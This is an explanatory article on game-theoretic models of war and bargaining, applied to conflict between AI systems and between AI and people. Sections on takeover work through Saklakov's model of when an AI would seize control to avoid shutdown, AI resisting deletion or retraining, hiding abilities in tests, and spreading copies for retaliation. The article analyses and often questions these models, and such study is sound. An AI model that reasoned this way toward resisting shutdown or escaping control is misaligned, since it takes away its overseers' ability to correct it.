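# War and cooperation among AI systems: game-theoretic models of when attacking a victim is too costly

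## Why would it be puzzling for AI systems to fight?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. When several AI agents want the same scarce things, such as computing time, money or control of a network, their goals conflict, and some of them may be able to settle the conflict by force. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides models of when they would fight and when they would coexist. Economists and political scientists developed most of these models for wars between states, and AI safety researchers now apply them to AI systems.

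One AI system could attack another by deleting its files, persuading its operators to switch it off, or seizing the computers it runs on. It could also corrupt the victim's data, so that the victim keeps running but works badly. Or it could use physical force, through drones and other machines or through people whom it pays or deceives. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), suggests that a war between AI systems and people might be largely digital, with the two sides fighting over crucial information or large parts of the internet.

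The models require only agents that have goals and can harm one another. An agent has a goal, in this sense, if its choices reliably favour some outcomes over others, whether or not it has feelings. Goldstein intends his analysis to cover a single very powerful agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, and a union or corporation of different AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* also covers people who rely on narrow but powerful AI tools. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* defines bargaining as any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from algorithmic trading and lawsuits to negotiations over the settlement of space.

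### The concepts the models use

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is by an agent's own standard. If an agent cares only about computing time, ten hours might have a payoff of 10 and no hours a payoff of 0. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, so a 50% chance of ten hours and a 50% chance of none has an expected payoff of 5.

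A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. For example, two delivery robots that meet in a corridor pass safely if both keep right or if both keep left, and each of these combinations is a Nash equilibrium. If one keeps to its right and the other to its left, they collide, and this is not an equilibrium because either robot could have avoided the collision by switching sides.

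Players who want the same thing can still fail to coordinate when a game has several equilibria. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models then had to clear a path together in simulated traffic. Although they shared this goal, they failed in 31 of 40 trials, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The failure rate is weak evidence about current systems, because these were old models with no chance to agree on a rule beforehand.

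The prisoner's dilemma is a game with a different difficulty. Suppose that each of two agents, A and B, can raid the other's computers or leave them alone, with these payoffs:

| | B leaves A alone | B raids A |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves B alone** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A raids B** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A gets more by raiding, whether B leaves it alone (5 instead of 3) or raids it (1 instead of 0). The same holds for B. Mutual raiding is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and each agent gets 1, although each would get 3 if neither raided.

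Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose that A and B share ten hours of computing time, and A moves first, claiming either five hours or eight. B then either accepts the rest or wipes the system so that both get nothing. B announces that it will wipe the system if A claims eight. If A believes this, A claims five, and neither agent can gain by changing its plan alone. But if A did claim eight, B would have to choose between two hours and none, and would take the two. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every player's plan is still its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game, A claims eight and B accepts.

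The last concept is the discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, ten hours of computing time next week count as nine hours today, and ten hours the week after count as 8.1. δ also accounts for the chance that there is no next period. A perfectly patient agent whose operators have a one in ten chance of retiring it each week also has a δ of 0.9. δ matters when the same agents keep meeting, but not in a dispute that a single war would settle for good.

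### The bargaining range

The standard model of the choice between war and settlement comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist Fearon (1995). Two parties, A and B, dispute a good that they can divide in any proportion. The whole good is worth 1, so if A's share is x, B's share is 1 − x. They can agree on a division or fight. If they fight, A wins the whole good with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, both measured as shares of the good's value.

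A's expected payoff from war is therefore

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A.

A does better with a settlement than with war whenever its share x is larger than p − c_A. B's expected payoff from war is 1 − p − c_B, so B does better with a settlement whenever 1 − x > 1 − p − c_B, or equivalently x < p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to war for every x between p − c_A and p + c_B, an interval called the bargaining range. Its width is (p + c_B) − (p − c_A) = c_A + c_B, the sum of the two sides' costs of war. Changing A's chance of winning, p, moves the range but doesn't change its width.

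Suppose AI systems A and B are competing for the capacity of a data centre. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15 of the prize's total value. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 to B. A prefers any share above 0.6 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.15, so both do better under any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.85. The width of this range is 0.25, the sum of the two costs. If they split the data centre 70 to 30, for example, A gets 0.7 instead of 0.6 and B gets 0.3 instead of 0.15, so together they keep the 0.25 that fighting would have destroyed.

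Which division they settle on depends on how they bargain. If A can make one final demand and B can only accept or fight, then in the subgame perfect equilibrium B accepts a demand that leaves it as well off as war would. So A, if it knows B's costs, demands 0.85 and gets it. With the roles reversed, B offers A 0.6 and A accepts, so there is no war in either case.

Peace also holds whatever the initial division. Suppose that A holds only 0.4 of the data centre. A would rather fight than keep 0.4, but B would rather concede than fight, so B gives up enough to bring the division into the range that both prefer to war. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, shows that the two sides can never both prefer war to the current division, because what they expect from war adds up to less than the whole prize (0.75 in the example). He also points out that even a side that is certain to lose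 keeps some bargaining power, because it can still inflict losses on the winner. If p were 1 and A's cost stayed at 0.1, A would accept any share above 0.9.

Since c_A and c_B are shares of the prize, the same damage matters less when the prize is larger. If a war would destroy 100 processors on A's side and the prize is 1,000 processors, c_A is 0.1. If the prize is only 100 processors, c_A is 1, and A would not fight even if it were sure to win. As the prize grows, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war shrinks but never disappears. How the costs are divided between A and B also makes little difference. In Goldstein's version of the model, war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize and the winner takes what is left. With p = 0.7 and a quarter of the prize destroyed, war is worth 0.525 to A and 0.225 to B, so they can settle anywhere between 0.525 and 0.775. This division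 of the costs shifts the range but leaves its width at 0.25.

### The puzzle, and some answers that do not solve it

If war costs anything at all, both sides prefer some settlement to fighting, so it is puzzling that they ever fight. Powell (2006) calls this the "inefficiency puzzle of war". It applies to AI agents as much as to states, and perhaps more strongly if the agents are good at working out what a fight would cost them.

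An explanation of war has to show why the two sides could not reach a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that the common answer, that an agent fights when it expects to gain more than it loses, does not do this. In the example, A expects 0.6 from fighting, which is better than giving up and getting nothing, but it would do better still with 0.7 and no fight.

Another answer is anarchy, the absence of any authority that could stop an attack or enforce an agreement. AI agents might be in that position if no operator or court can control them. But anarchy alone does not make a settlement break down. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) points out that where striking first brings no advantage, a division in proportion to strength is self-enforcing. With a 70 to 30 division, A would get 0.6 by breaking the agreement but has 0.7 by keeping it, and B would get 0.15 by breaking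 it but has 0.3 by keeping it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents raid although both prefer peace, because the payoffs reward a surprise raid. In the table, an agent that raids a peaceful neighbour gets 5, where peace would have given it 3. Fearon's basic model gives no such advantage to a surprise attack, which just starts the war with the same p and the same costs as any other war. Which of the two games a pair of AI agents is playing depends on how much a victim can still do after the first blow, so the lack of anyone to enforce the peace isn't enough reason to assume a prisoner's dilemma.

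What can stop two sides from reaching a settlement that both of them want? The literature has four standard answers.

- **Private information.** One side knows something about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not, and it has reason to exaggerate, so the two may disagree about where the range lies.
- **Commitment problems.** A settlement that both sides want today fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it, after a power shift for instance, and cannot bind itself not to.
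- **Miscoordination.** The range contains many divisions, and the two sides may insist on different ones, as when A holds out for 0.8 and B for a division that gives A 0.65.
- **Indivisible goods.** If the prize must go whole to one side or the other, there may be no possible division inside the range.

Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains war, because a side that gives up the whole prize can be compensated with something else, or the parties can take turns or draw lots. He reports that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. His objection looks at least as strong for AI agents, since computing time, storage and money can all be divided into small amounts, although control of a single off-switch would be a harder case.

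*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that even a sufficiently intelligent agent could not count on overcoming all four mechanisms by reasoning, because bargaining well is a separate skill from general competence. It cites humanity's record of catastrophic wars, but that record is weak evidence about agents far more capable than people. The mechanisms themselves are better evidence, because intelligence does not reliably reveal a rival's secrets or make a promise more binding when the agent would later gain by breaking it.

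### From states to AI agents

Fearon built the model for states, and its result depends on assumptions that he thought mild for them. Some carry over easily to AI systems. There is some true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it, and most of the disputed goods can be divided. Bargaining can also break down without leading to war. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies bargaining theory to people and AI systems without assuming that they turn to violence if they fail to agree. In its model, people can influence the AI through what they supply, such as labour and chips, and through the losses they can impose.

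Fearon's assumption about attitudes to risk is less straightforward. He assumes that each side likes a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. He finds this plausible for leaders, who usually want to keep their territory and their office. That reason doesn't carry over to an AI agent, whose attitude to risk would be whatever its training produced. Suppose that both agents in the example like risk, so that a share of x has a payoff of only x². A will then accept no less than about 0.77, and B will concede no more than about 0.61, so no division satisfies both. They could still toss a weighted coin for the whole data centre, with a 0.7 chance for A. Each would expect a higher payoff than from war because they would avoid the losses from fighting. But as Baliga and Sjöström note, crediting Powell, the loser may have no way to commit itself to respecting the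 result.

Four further assumptions are doubtful for AI agents.

The model treats each side as a unitary actor, with one set of preferences and one decision. AI agents might fit this assumption better than states, which fit it badly. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers can give several AI systems identical goals, which rarely happens with people. Yet the driving models had the same goal and still got in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues also warn that a group of agents may develop goals that none of its members has, which would make it unclear whom a rival would have to bargain with.

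The model also holds each side's goals fixed. Goldstein stresses that developers do not directly write an AI system's goals. The system acquires them in training, and it may behave in surprising ways in situations unlike those it was trained on. Developers can also retrain it. A settlement at 0.7 satisfies the current version of A, but if a later version is more willing to bear the costs of war, its minimum will rise and it may no longer accept that settlement.

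Baliga and Sjöström list "two unitary actors" among the simplifications of their survey. This assumption is often tolerable for states, since a new state does not appear overnight. But software copies easily, as Hammond and colleagues point out, and one costly training run can yield millions of running instances. If B makes a thousand copies of itself and they act as one, A still faces a single opponent with a different p. But if each copy can attack on its own, a deal with B binds only one agent out of a thousand, and A may have little reason to make concessions for it.

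Last, the model assumes that fighting is costly to both sides and that each side takes its own costs into account. An agent with backups on distant machines may lose little when an enemy destroys the hardware it is running on. An agent that fights on its owner's computers may leave the costs to the owner, much as political leaders sometimes leave the costs of a war to soldiers and citizens, a possibility that Fearon deliberately set aside. These cases weaken the argument less than it might seem, because the width of the range is the sum of the two costs. If A's cost falls to zero in the example, A asks for more than 0.7 and B still concedes up to 0.85. If both costs fall to zero, the range shrinks to the single point 0.7, and neither side has anything to lose by fighting.

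The bargaining range closes only if an agent values the harm itself. Suppose that damage to B were worth 0.3 to A. A's net cost of war would be −0.2, and A would refuse any share below 0.9, which is more than B would ever concede. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* lists malevolent preferences among the possible causes of conflict. For agents without them, war usually destroys not only machines but also the trade that the two sides could have had afterwards. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that trade between people and AI systems creates immense value in the long run and that violence destroys it. An attacker that eliminates a useful trading partner loses this trade even if its own hardware is undamaged.

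## What does attacking a victim cost the attacker, and when is the victim too weak for it to matter?

Attacking has costs besides lost trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) names three: the resources that go into weapons, the damage that fighting does to what the attacker hopes to seize, and the risk that the victim hurts the attacker by fighting back. To see how the costs add up, suppose there is one attacker, A, and one victim, B, that B cannot take revenge later, and that nobody else will step in.

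### The attacker's balance

If B resists by locking its accounts, copying itself to other machines or cutting A off from the network, it lowers A's chance of winning, p, and raises A's cost of fighting, c_A. Destruction is easiest to count separately, because it shrinks what the winner takes. If d is the fraction of the prize that the war destroys, and c_A covers only the fighting, an attack is worth p(1 − d) − c_A to A.

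c_A also includes spending on arms, but this deters A only until A has spent it. If A would have to spend a month of computing time looking for weaknesses in B's software, that is a reason not to attack. Once A has found them, it can't get the month back by not attacking, so only the remaining costs matter.

If trade with B brings A an amount t in every period, starting now, then peace is worth t + δt + δ²t + … = t/(1 − δ). So A does better by attacking only if

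p(1 − d) − c_A > t/(1 − δ).

Suppose B owns a data centre worth 1 to A, and trade with B is worth 0.03 to A each period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, the trade is worth 0.03/0.05 = 0.6 in total. An attack would succeed with probability 0.9, destroy 30% of the data centre and cost A 0.1 in fighting. The attack is worth 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.53, so A prefers to trade. But if A finds a method that destroys only 10%, the attack is worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.71, and A attacks. A is indifferent when the attack would destroy about 22% of the data centre.

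Now suppose B is too weak to resist at all. Then p is 1, c_A is close to 0, and an attack is worth 1 − d. If A can also take over B's machines without breaking them, only trade protects B, and it must be worth more than everything B owns. In the example, that means more than 0.05 a period instead of 0.03.

Patience makes an attacker safer to live with if it would use up the prize at once, because a patient agent cares more about future trade. But patience can encourage an attack on a data centre, which yields computing time for years, because a patient agent cares more about that too. Suppose the data centre yields 0.05 a period, which at δ = 0.95 gives the value of 1 assumed above, and war destroys 30% of it. If δ rises to 0.99, the data centre is worth 5 and the trade is worth 3. An attack with the same fighting cost of 0.1 is worth 0.63 × 5 − 0.1 = 3.05. The more patient agent therefore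 attacks where the less patient one traded, because it bears the fighting cost once and keeps what is left of the data centre for years.

### Why the weaker side may fight harder

So far p has been a fixed number, but each side can change it by arming. Economists study this with contest models, in which rivals spend resources to improve their chances of winning a prize. Gordon Tullock proposed the standard formula, originally for people competing for political favours:

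p = x_A^m / (x_A^m + x_B^m).

Here x_A and x_B are what the two sides spend, and m is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly outspending a rival improves the odds of winning. An agent that spends twice as much as its rival wins with probability 2/3 if m = 1 and 16/17 if m = 4. Stergios Skaperdas later derived the formula from a few axioms, one of which is that only the ratio of the two sides' spending matters. *The theory of contests*, a survey, applies the framework to lawsuits, where the sides spend on legal fees, and to wars, where they spend on raising armies. A side can also spend on sabotaging its opponent, which may be the most natural case for AI agents.

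Under this formula, an agent that spends nothing loses everything to a rival that spends anything, so neither side can safely be unarmed. If the prize is worth 1 to both and m = 1, A chooses x_A to maximise x_A/(x_A + x_B) − x_A, and B chooses x_B in the same way. In equilibrium each spends a quarter of the prize. Together they use up half the prize, yet each has an even chance of winning, just as if both had spent the same tiny amount.

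Hirshleifer (1991) observed in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones. He called this the paradox of power, since one might expect the strong to grow ever stronger. His explanation is that the poorer side has more reason to fight, so it puts a larger share of its resources into fighting.

In a simple version, A has 90 processors and B has 10, and each processor can either produce one unit of output or fight. The two sides then divide the total output according to Tullock's formula with m = 1. B puts all 10 processors into fighting. A's best reply is to fight with about 22 and produce with the other 68. A gets about 47 units and B about 22, more than twice what B's processors could have produced. It is worthwhile for B to use all its processors for fighting because each one it takes out of production lowers the total output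 by one unit, and B bears less than a third of that loss.

In Hirshleifer's analysis, the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough. If m is 4 in the example, A fights with about 19 processors and takes 93% of the output, leaving B with about 5 units. Software attacks are probably among the more decisive kinds, since a single flaw may let an attacker into every machine that runs the same program.

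The paradox also applies more to differences in wealth than to differences in fighting skill. Suppose A and B have 50 processors each, with m = 1 again, but each of A's processors fights a hundred times as well as one of B's. In equilibrium, B puts about 45 processors into fighting and A about 5, and A still takes 91% of the output. People facing a much more capable AI system might be in B's position, where fighting harder would not help them much.

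Both versions treat the war as a single event. Mehlum and Moene (2005), in *Fighting against the odds*, studied struggles in which the winner gains an advantage in later ones, for instance through control of the army. This raises the stakes and reverses the conclusions of the one-off models, so fighting may become more intense as the two sides grow more unequal. Control of an off-switch, or of the computers that both agents run on, could give the winner the same kind of advantage.

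### Peace on the stronger side's terms

Costs high enough to prevent an attack give A a reason to settle, but not to settle fairly. In the version of the example with 10% destruction, an attack was worth 0.71 to A and trade only 0.6. A would leave B alone if B gave it 0.11, but B would give up far more than that. If the war also costs B 0.1, B can expect 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.01 from fighting, which is worse than handing over the data centre. If A can make one final demand, it can take almost everything except what B needs to go on trading.

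With 30% destruction, the same threat isn't credible. If B refuses to pay, A will trade, because trade is worth 0.6 to it and an attack only 0.53. Resistance therefore does more than improve a victim's chances in a war. Once it makes an attack worth less to the attacker than trade, the victim no longer has to pay for peace, although the attacker can still bargain hard over the terms of trade.

A weak agent that pays tribute and one that trades freely are both at peace, so an observer cannot tell them apart from the absence of fighting alone.

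### Humanity as the weaker side

The weak victim in much of this literature is humanity. Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by their power. People can reliably control a low-power system whatever its goals, while a high-power system could reliably overpower humanity and might not need anything from it. Their analysis concerns the moderate-power systems in between, which might win a conflict with people but would run a real risk by starting one. Goldstein limits his own paper in the same way, noting that strategic models don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power grows. In the attacker's balance, the ant-hill case is the one where p is 1 and c_A is 0.

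Salib and Goldstein model people and AI systems as two players that can each attack or ignore the other. Attacks by people include switching the AI off, retraining it and taking total control of it. An attack by the AI is anything that might stop people from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are a thousand times those of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, so mutual attack is again the only Nash equilibrium.

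People have a reason to attack AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Under present law, a company owns its AI system and everything the system produces, so anything the system does for its own goals is a loss to the company. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40%. It is worth much less than one with 80% overlap, so the owner has a reason to replace it, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to resist. Each side also has a reason to make its attack final, because an opponent that survives could regroup and strike back.

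Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but concede that it could instead be an assurance game, in which each side wants peace if the other does, or a game of chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of the three to escape. The model therefore shows what would follow from prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and is not evidence that people and AI systems will have them.

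Legal penalties for the AI would not help, they argue, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to fear from a court. They then consider a right against deletion and against forced changes to the AI's goals. Its owner could still make it work all the time, but the law would rule out the worst treatment. The payoffs become:

| | People exploit the AI | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
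| **AI attacks** | AI gets 1,000, people get 1,000 | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| **AI obeys** | AI gets 1,500, people get 3,500 | AI gets 3,000, people get 3,000 |

The only Nash equilibrium is now for people to exploit the AI and for the AI to obey. This outcome is peaceful but unfair to the AI. People would also be less safe if they became kinder and ignored the AI, because it would then do better by attacking them.

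This peace is also fragile. It requires the AI to get more than 1,000 when it obeys and people to get more than 3,000 when they exploit it, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide between them. If a lone attack in the original game were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough. People also cannot credibly promise to keep respecting such rights when AI systems improve.

Since the original payoffs are symmetric, the AI and people can swap roles. If a stronger AI exploited people a little less harshly than they feared, it would get 3,500 and people who obeyed would get 1,500. People would put up with this because they could expect only 1,000 from fighting, which is the same reasoning that keeps the AI from fighting in the table.

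Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But the parties could make ordinary bargains, such as trading computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain would leave both sides slightly better off, and the gains would add up over time.

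In the original game, a lone attack yields 2,000 more than mutual peace, so trade has to be worth more than 2,000 to each side (100 a period at δ = 0.95) to remove the incentive to attack a peaceful partner. Peace would then be an equilibrium, but so would mutual attack, because an agent that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and 0 by waiting. Trade on this scale turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the two sides still have to trust each other to choose peace.

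### When would an AI system try to take control?

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, January 2026) models the same conflict from the AI's side alone. The AI earns a reward of 1 in each period while it runs, and in every period people shut it down with probability s. It can accept this risk, or it can seize control at a cost C, after which nobody can ever shut it down.

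If it accepts the risk, it expects 1/(1 − δ(1 − s)). If it seizes control, it loses the current period's reward, pays C and then collects the reward for ever, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) − C. Saklakov calls the difference between the second amount and the first the AI's confrontation incentive. It is positive whenever C is below

C* = δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − s)).

With δ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown in each period, seizing control is worth 99 − C and accepting the risk is worth 50.25. The AI therefore does better by seizing control if C is less than 48.75 periods' worth of reward. With δ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, that threshold falls to about 3.7.

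Saklakov then adds a human player who can trust the AI or shut it down first. If both sides know that the AI's incentive is zero or positive, there is no peaceful equilibrium, because the AI has no reason to hold back and the human therefore has good reason to shut it down. If the incentive is negative, peace can be an equilibrium. He concludes that an AI whose values do not forbid harming people will almost inevitably want to remove human control.

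The formula doesn't support such a broad conclusion. In one of his own examples, with δ = 0.99, s = 0.01 and a cost of 50, the AI does slightly better by staying under human control. The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If failure meant shutdown, the same AI would need a chance of success above about 51% to justify an attempt, even at zero cost, because staying under control is worth 50.25 and a successful takeover is worth 99.

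The model also leaves out anything that people do for the AI. If working with them doubled its reward in each period, accepting the risk would be worth 100.5, and a takeover would not benefit the AI, however little it lost by attacking.

The shutdown risk depends partly on people. If they cut it from 1% to 0.1% a period, the most the AI would give up for control falls from 48.75 to about 8. A lower risk would make a patient AI less inclined to rebel, but people would also be slower to stop one that was about to rebel anyway. Saklakov keeps the AI's incentive fixed in his two-player game, although he notes that it would rise if the AI expected people to strike first.

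### Many human actors, and AI systems that can do without them

Both models treat humanity as one player, though people rarely act as one. Salib and Goldstein defend this simplification by arguing that law coordinates millions of people: if an AI resisted its owner, the police and the courts would take the owner's side by default. They also observe that a company that shuts down an AI keeps the benefit, while anyone who might support the company shares the risk of retaliation. This makes the problem worse than the model suggests, because a company that bears only part of the risk decides whether to shut down the AI, even if humanity as a whole might prefer to leave it alone. Saklakov adds that some groups might want to shut an AI down while others want to keep it running for their own advantage, and that a group that fears its rivals might try to capture the AI first.

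Trade also deters attack less when humans are divided into separate groups. An AI that trades with ten groups and attacks one of them loses only the trade that the other nine cannot replace. Its strong reason not to destroy everyone is therefore much weaker when applied to any one group, unless the others would come to that group's aid.

The other objection is that an advanced AI will have no use for human labour. Salib and Goldstein reply that, by the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 pages of code or do 10 repairs, and a person can write one page or do one repair. The AI gives up 10 pages of code for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. If the AI writes five pages for the person in exchange for each repair, both gain. Salib and Goldstein expect such bargains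 to remain possible for much longer than many people think.

This shows that an AI can gain from trading with people, but trade makes sparing them worthwhile only if it is worth more than the land, power and materials they use. If the electricity that keeps one person fed and at work could run a machine that does two repairs an hour, the AI would gain more by taking the electricity. The gain from trade also depends on the AI's own time being scarce, and an AI that can easily copy itself gives up less when it does a repair. Trade protects people best while they still do work that machines would need many resources to do, which is also when people are best able to resist.

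### Why both sides might want peace and still fight

Goldstein argues that people and AI systems might fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to war, partly because they may disagree about who would win. In the earlier data-centre example, war costs the two sides 0.1 and 0.15. A may overrate its chance of winning, p, or B may underrate it. If A's estimate of p exceeds B's by more than 0.25, the sum of the two costs, no settlement is acceptable to both.

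Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between people and AIs. A benchmark score does not translate into a chance of winning a war, there has been no earlier war between people and machines to learn from, and weapons that work on one side may do nothing to the other. The two sides could still arrive at the same estimate if these things are equally hard for both to judge. Goldstein answers that they may analyse evidence in very different ways, and that many people will refuse to believe that an AI could fight at all. In the example, people who put the AI's chance of winning at zero would concede at most 0.15 of the prize, however strong the AI was.

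Developers can, however, run copies of an AI system in simulated conflicts, which no state can do with a foreign army, and Goldstein himself recommends such war games. But the AI might hide its abilities in such a test if it expected people to use the results against it.

Goldstein also thinks that AI systems will grow stronger too quickly for a bargain to last. More computing power and data bring steady improvement, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may eventually improve themselves. People who expect the AI to be stronger next year have a reason to fight now, before it can demand better terms. Some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch, for example, becomes weaker and so less able to insist on whatever it received in return.

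Goldstein's third argument is about how far a war would escalate. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that enemies often limit a war without a formal agreement because both can see an obvious place to stop, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and other weapons. These focal points work best when both sides have something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in exchange for the safety of their own, and some of the AI systems' data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster that people would destroy if AI systems attacked that city.

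This third argument better explains why a war might become total than why one would begin. If both sides expect any war to be total, the costs c_A and c_B are larger, so both sides have more reason to avoid war.

### Agents that do not mind the cost

All of these calculations assume that the attacker dislikes the costs of war. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, uses the term conflict-prone preferences for goals that make fighting more attractive, such as spite, unforgivingness and a taste for risk. He thinks it unlikely that an agent would find conflict costless. But even weaker conflict-prone preferences leave fewer settlements that both sides prefer to war, which makes every other cause of conflict more dangerous.

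A little spite can be enough to make A attack. In the example with 30% destruction, A preferred trade worth 0.6 to an attack worth 0.53. B would lose 93% of its data centre on average in that attack, because it loses all of it with probability 0.9 and 30% of it otherwise. If A values each unit of harm to B at 0.1, the attack is worth 0.53 + 0.093 = 0.623 to A, which is more than trade, so A attacks.

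An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it wants. This makes the empty threats described above real. If a victim refused to pay tribute, an ordinary attacker would go back to trading, but an unforgiving one would attack at a loss. A victim that knows this may pay. If two unforgiving agents want different settlements, they fight, even though neither decided to bind itself.

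Appetite for risk matters most when the attack is unlikely to succeed. Suppose A owns 0.1 and can either trade to reach a certain total of 0.7 or spend the 0.1 on an attack. The attack has an even chance of winning the whole prize of 1, undamaged, and otherwise leaves A with nothing. It yields 0.5 on average, so a risk-neutral agent trades. If an agent's payoff is instead the square of what it owns, trade is worth 0.49 and the attack 0.5, so it attacks.

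An AI system could develop such preferences without anyone intending it. When developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain an advantage by accepting a loss that hurts its rivals more. Clifton compares this to the evolutionary pressures that may have produced spite. An AI might also learn to be aggressive from data about human choices if it fails to correct for biases that make people more hostile than they would want to be on reflection. He suggests finding and removing training environments that reward these preferences, provided that the agents remain competitive without them.

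## When does the prospect of retaliation keep an AI system from attacking?

In the models so far, B could resist an attack but could not retaliate afterwards. If A and B keep meeting, B may be able to retaliate in later periods, and A then has to weigh a one-time gain against a long series of losses.

Suppose that peace pays A an amount R in every period. An attack pays A an amount T in the period when it attacks, and w in every later period, when B retaliates. T is larger than both R and w. Peace is worth R/(1 − δ) in total, and attacking is worth T + δw/(1 − δ). A therefore does at least as well by holding back if

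R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δw,

or equivalently

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − w).

In the raiding game described earlier, R is 3 for each agent and T is 5. If B answers a raid by raiding forever, w is 1. The threshold is 2/4, so A does not raid if δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, peace is worth 30 and a raid is worth 5 + 9 = 14. At δ = 0.4, peace is worth 5 and a raid about 5.7.

Because δ accounts for the chance that there is no next period, replacing agents often may make them harder to deter, unless each agent cares what happens to its successor.

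Slow retaliation also weakens deterrence. If A secretly steals computing time, it collects T every week until B notices and responds. With a weekly δ of 0.9, A doesn't benefit from the theft if B responds after six weeks, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53, but does if B responds after seven, because 0.9⁷ is 0.48. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) derives the same condition for agreements between states and calls this delay the detection lag.

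Whether an agent attacks also depends on how the gains from peace are divided. Suppose that A gets only 2 of the six units that peace yields and B gets 4. A's threshold is then 3/4 and B's is 1/4, so A is the one that might attack. Fearon shows that when both sides would lose equally from a breakdown, even divisions are the easiest to enforce. With δ = 0.6, neither agent attacks if both get at least 2.6. With δ = 0.9, each needs only 1.4. An agent that would do worse in a war also accepts worse terms. If retaliation would leave A with 0 instead of 1, A would keep the peace at δ = 0.6 for a share of only 2.

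### Retaliation has to survive the attack

This all assumes that B survives the attack. Suppose instead that the attack eliminates B, and that A keeps B's machines and gets 3.5 in every later period. The threshold is then 2/1.5, or about 1.33, which δ cannot reach because it is never larger than 1. A is not deterred however patient it is, because attacking makes it better off in the period of the attack and in every later one. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) argues that, for adversaries in general, threats of future punishment cannot keep the peace if the loser of a war is no longer there to carry them out.

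If B's ability to retaliate survives half the time, w averages 2.25, and δ must be at least about 0.73 to deter A. If it survives less than a fifth of the time, w averages more than 3 and no δ is high enough. Retaliation therefore deters A only if B's means of retaliating are likely enough to survive the attack. Formidable weapons do not protect B if they all sit in one data centre that A can disable in a minute.

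In nuclear strategy, a second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Missile submarines provide it because an attacker cannot find and sink all of them at once. An AI agent might get the same protection by running copies of itself at several sites. Suppose that A can disable each site independently with probability 0.9. If B runs at a single site, it survives 10% of the time and cannot deter A at all. If B runs at ten sites, at least one survives about 65% of the time. If one surviving site is enough to retaliate in full, the threshold falls to about 0.64.

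But the sites have to fail independently. If all ten run the same software, a single flaw may let A disable them together, in which case ten copies protect B no better than one. Separate power supplies, operators and software may protect B more than additional copies would.

A backup gives weaker protection than a running copy. It may preserve B's data and goals, but it can't retaliate until someone restores it to a working machine with access to something A values. If only people can restore it, whether B retaliates depends on them. Restoring the backup also adds to the delay before A suffers any loss.

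The attacker can use the same methods. If A is spread over many sites, B's retaliation may reduce A's payoff only to 2.5 instead of 1, which raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. Technology that makes every agent harder to destroy therefore helps more victims survive to retaliate, but it also makes their retaliation less harmful. In this example, survival matters more, because a patient attacker can still be deterred when w is 2.5, but not when it eliminates the victim and w is 3.5.

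### Grim trigger and tit-for-tat

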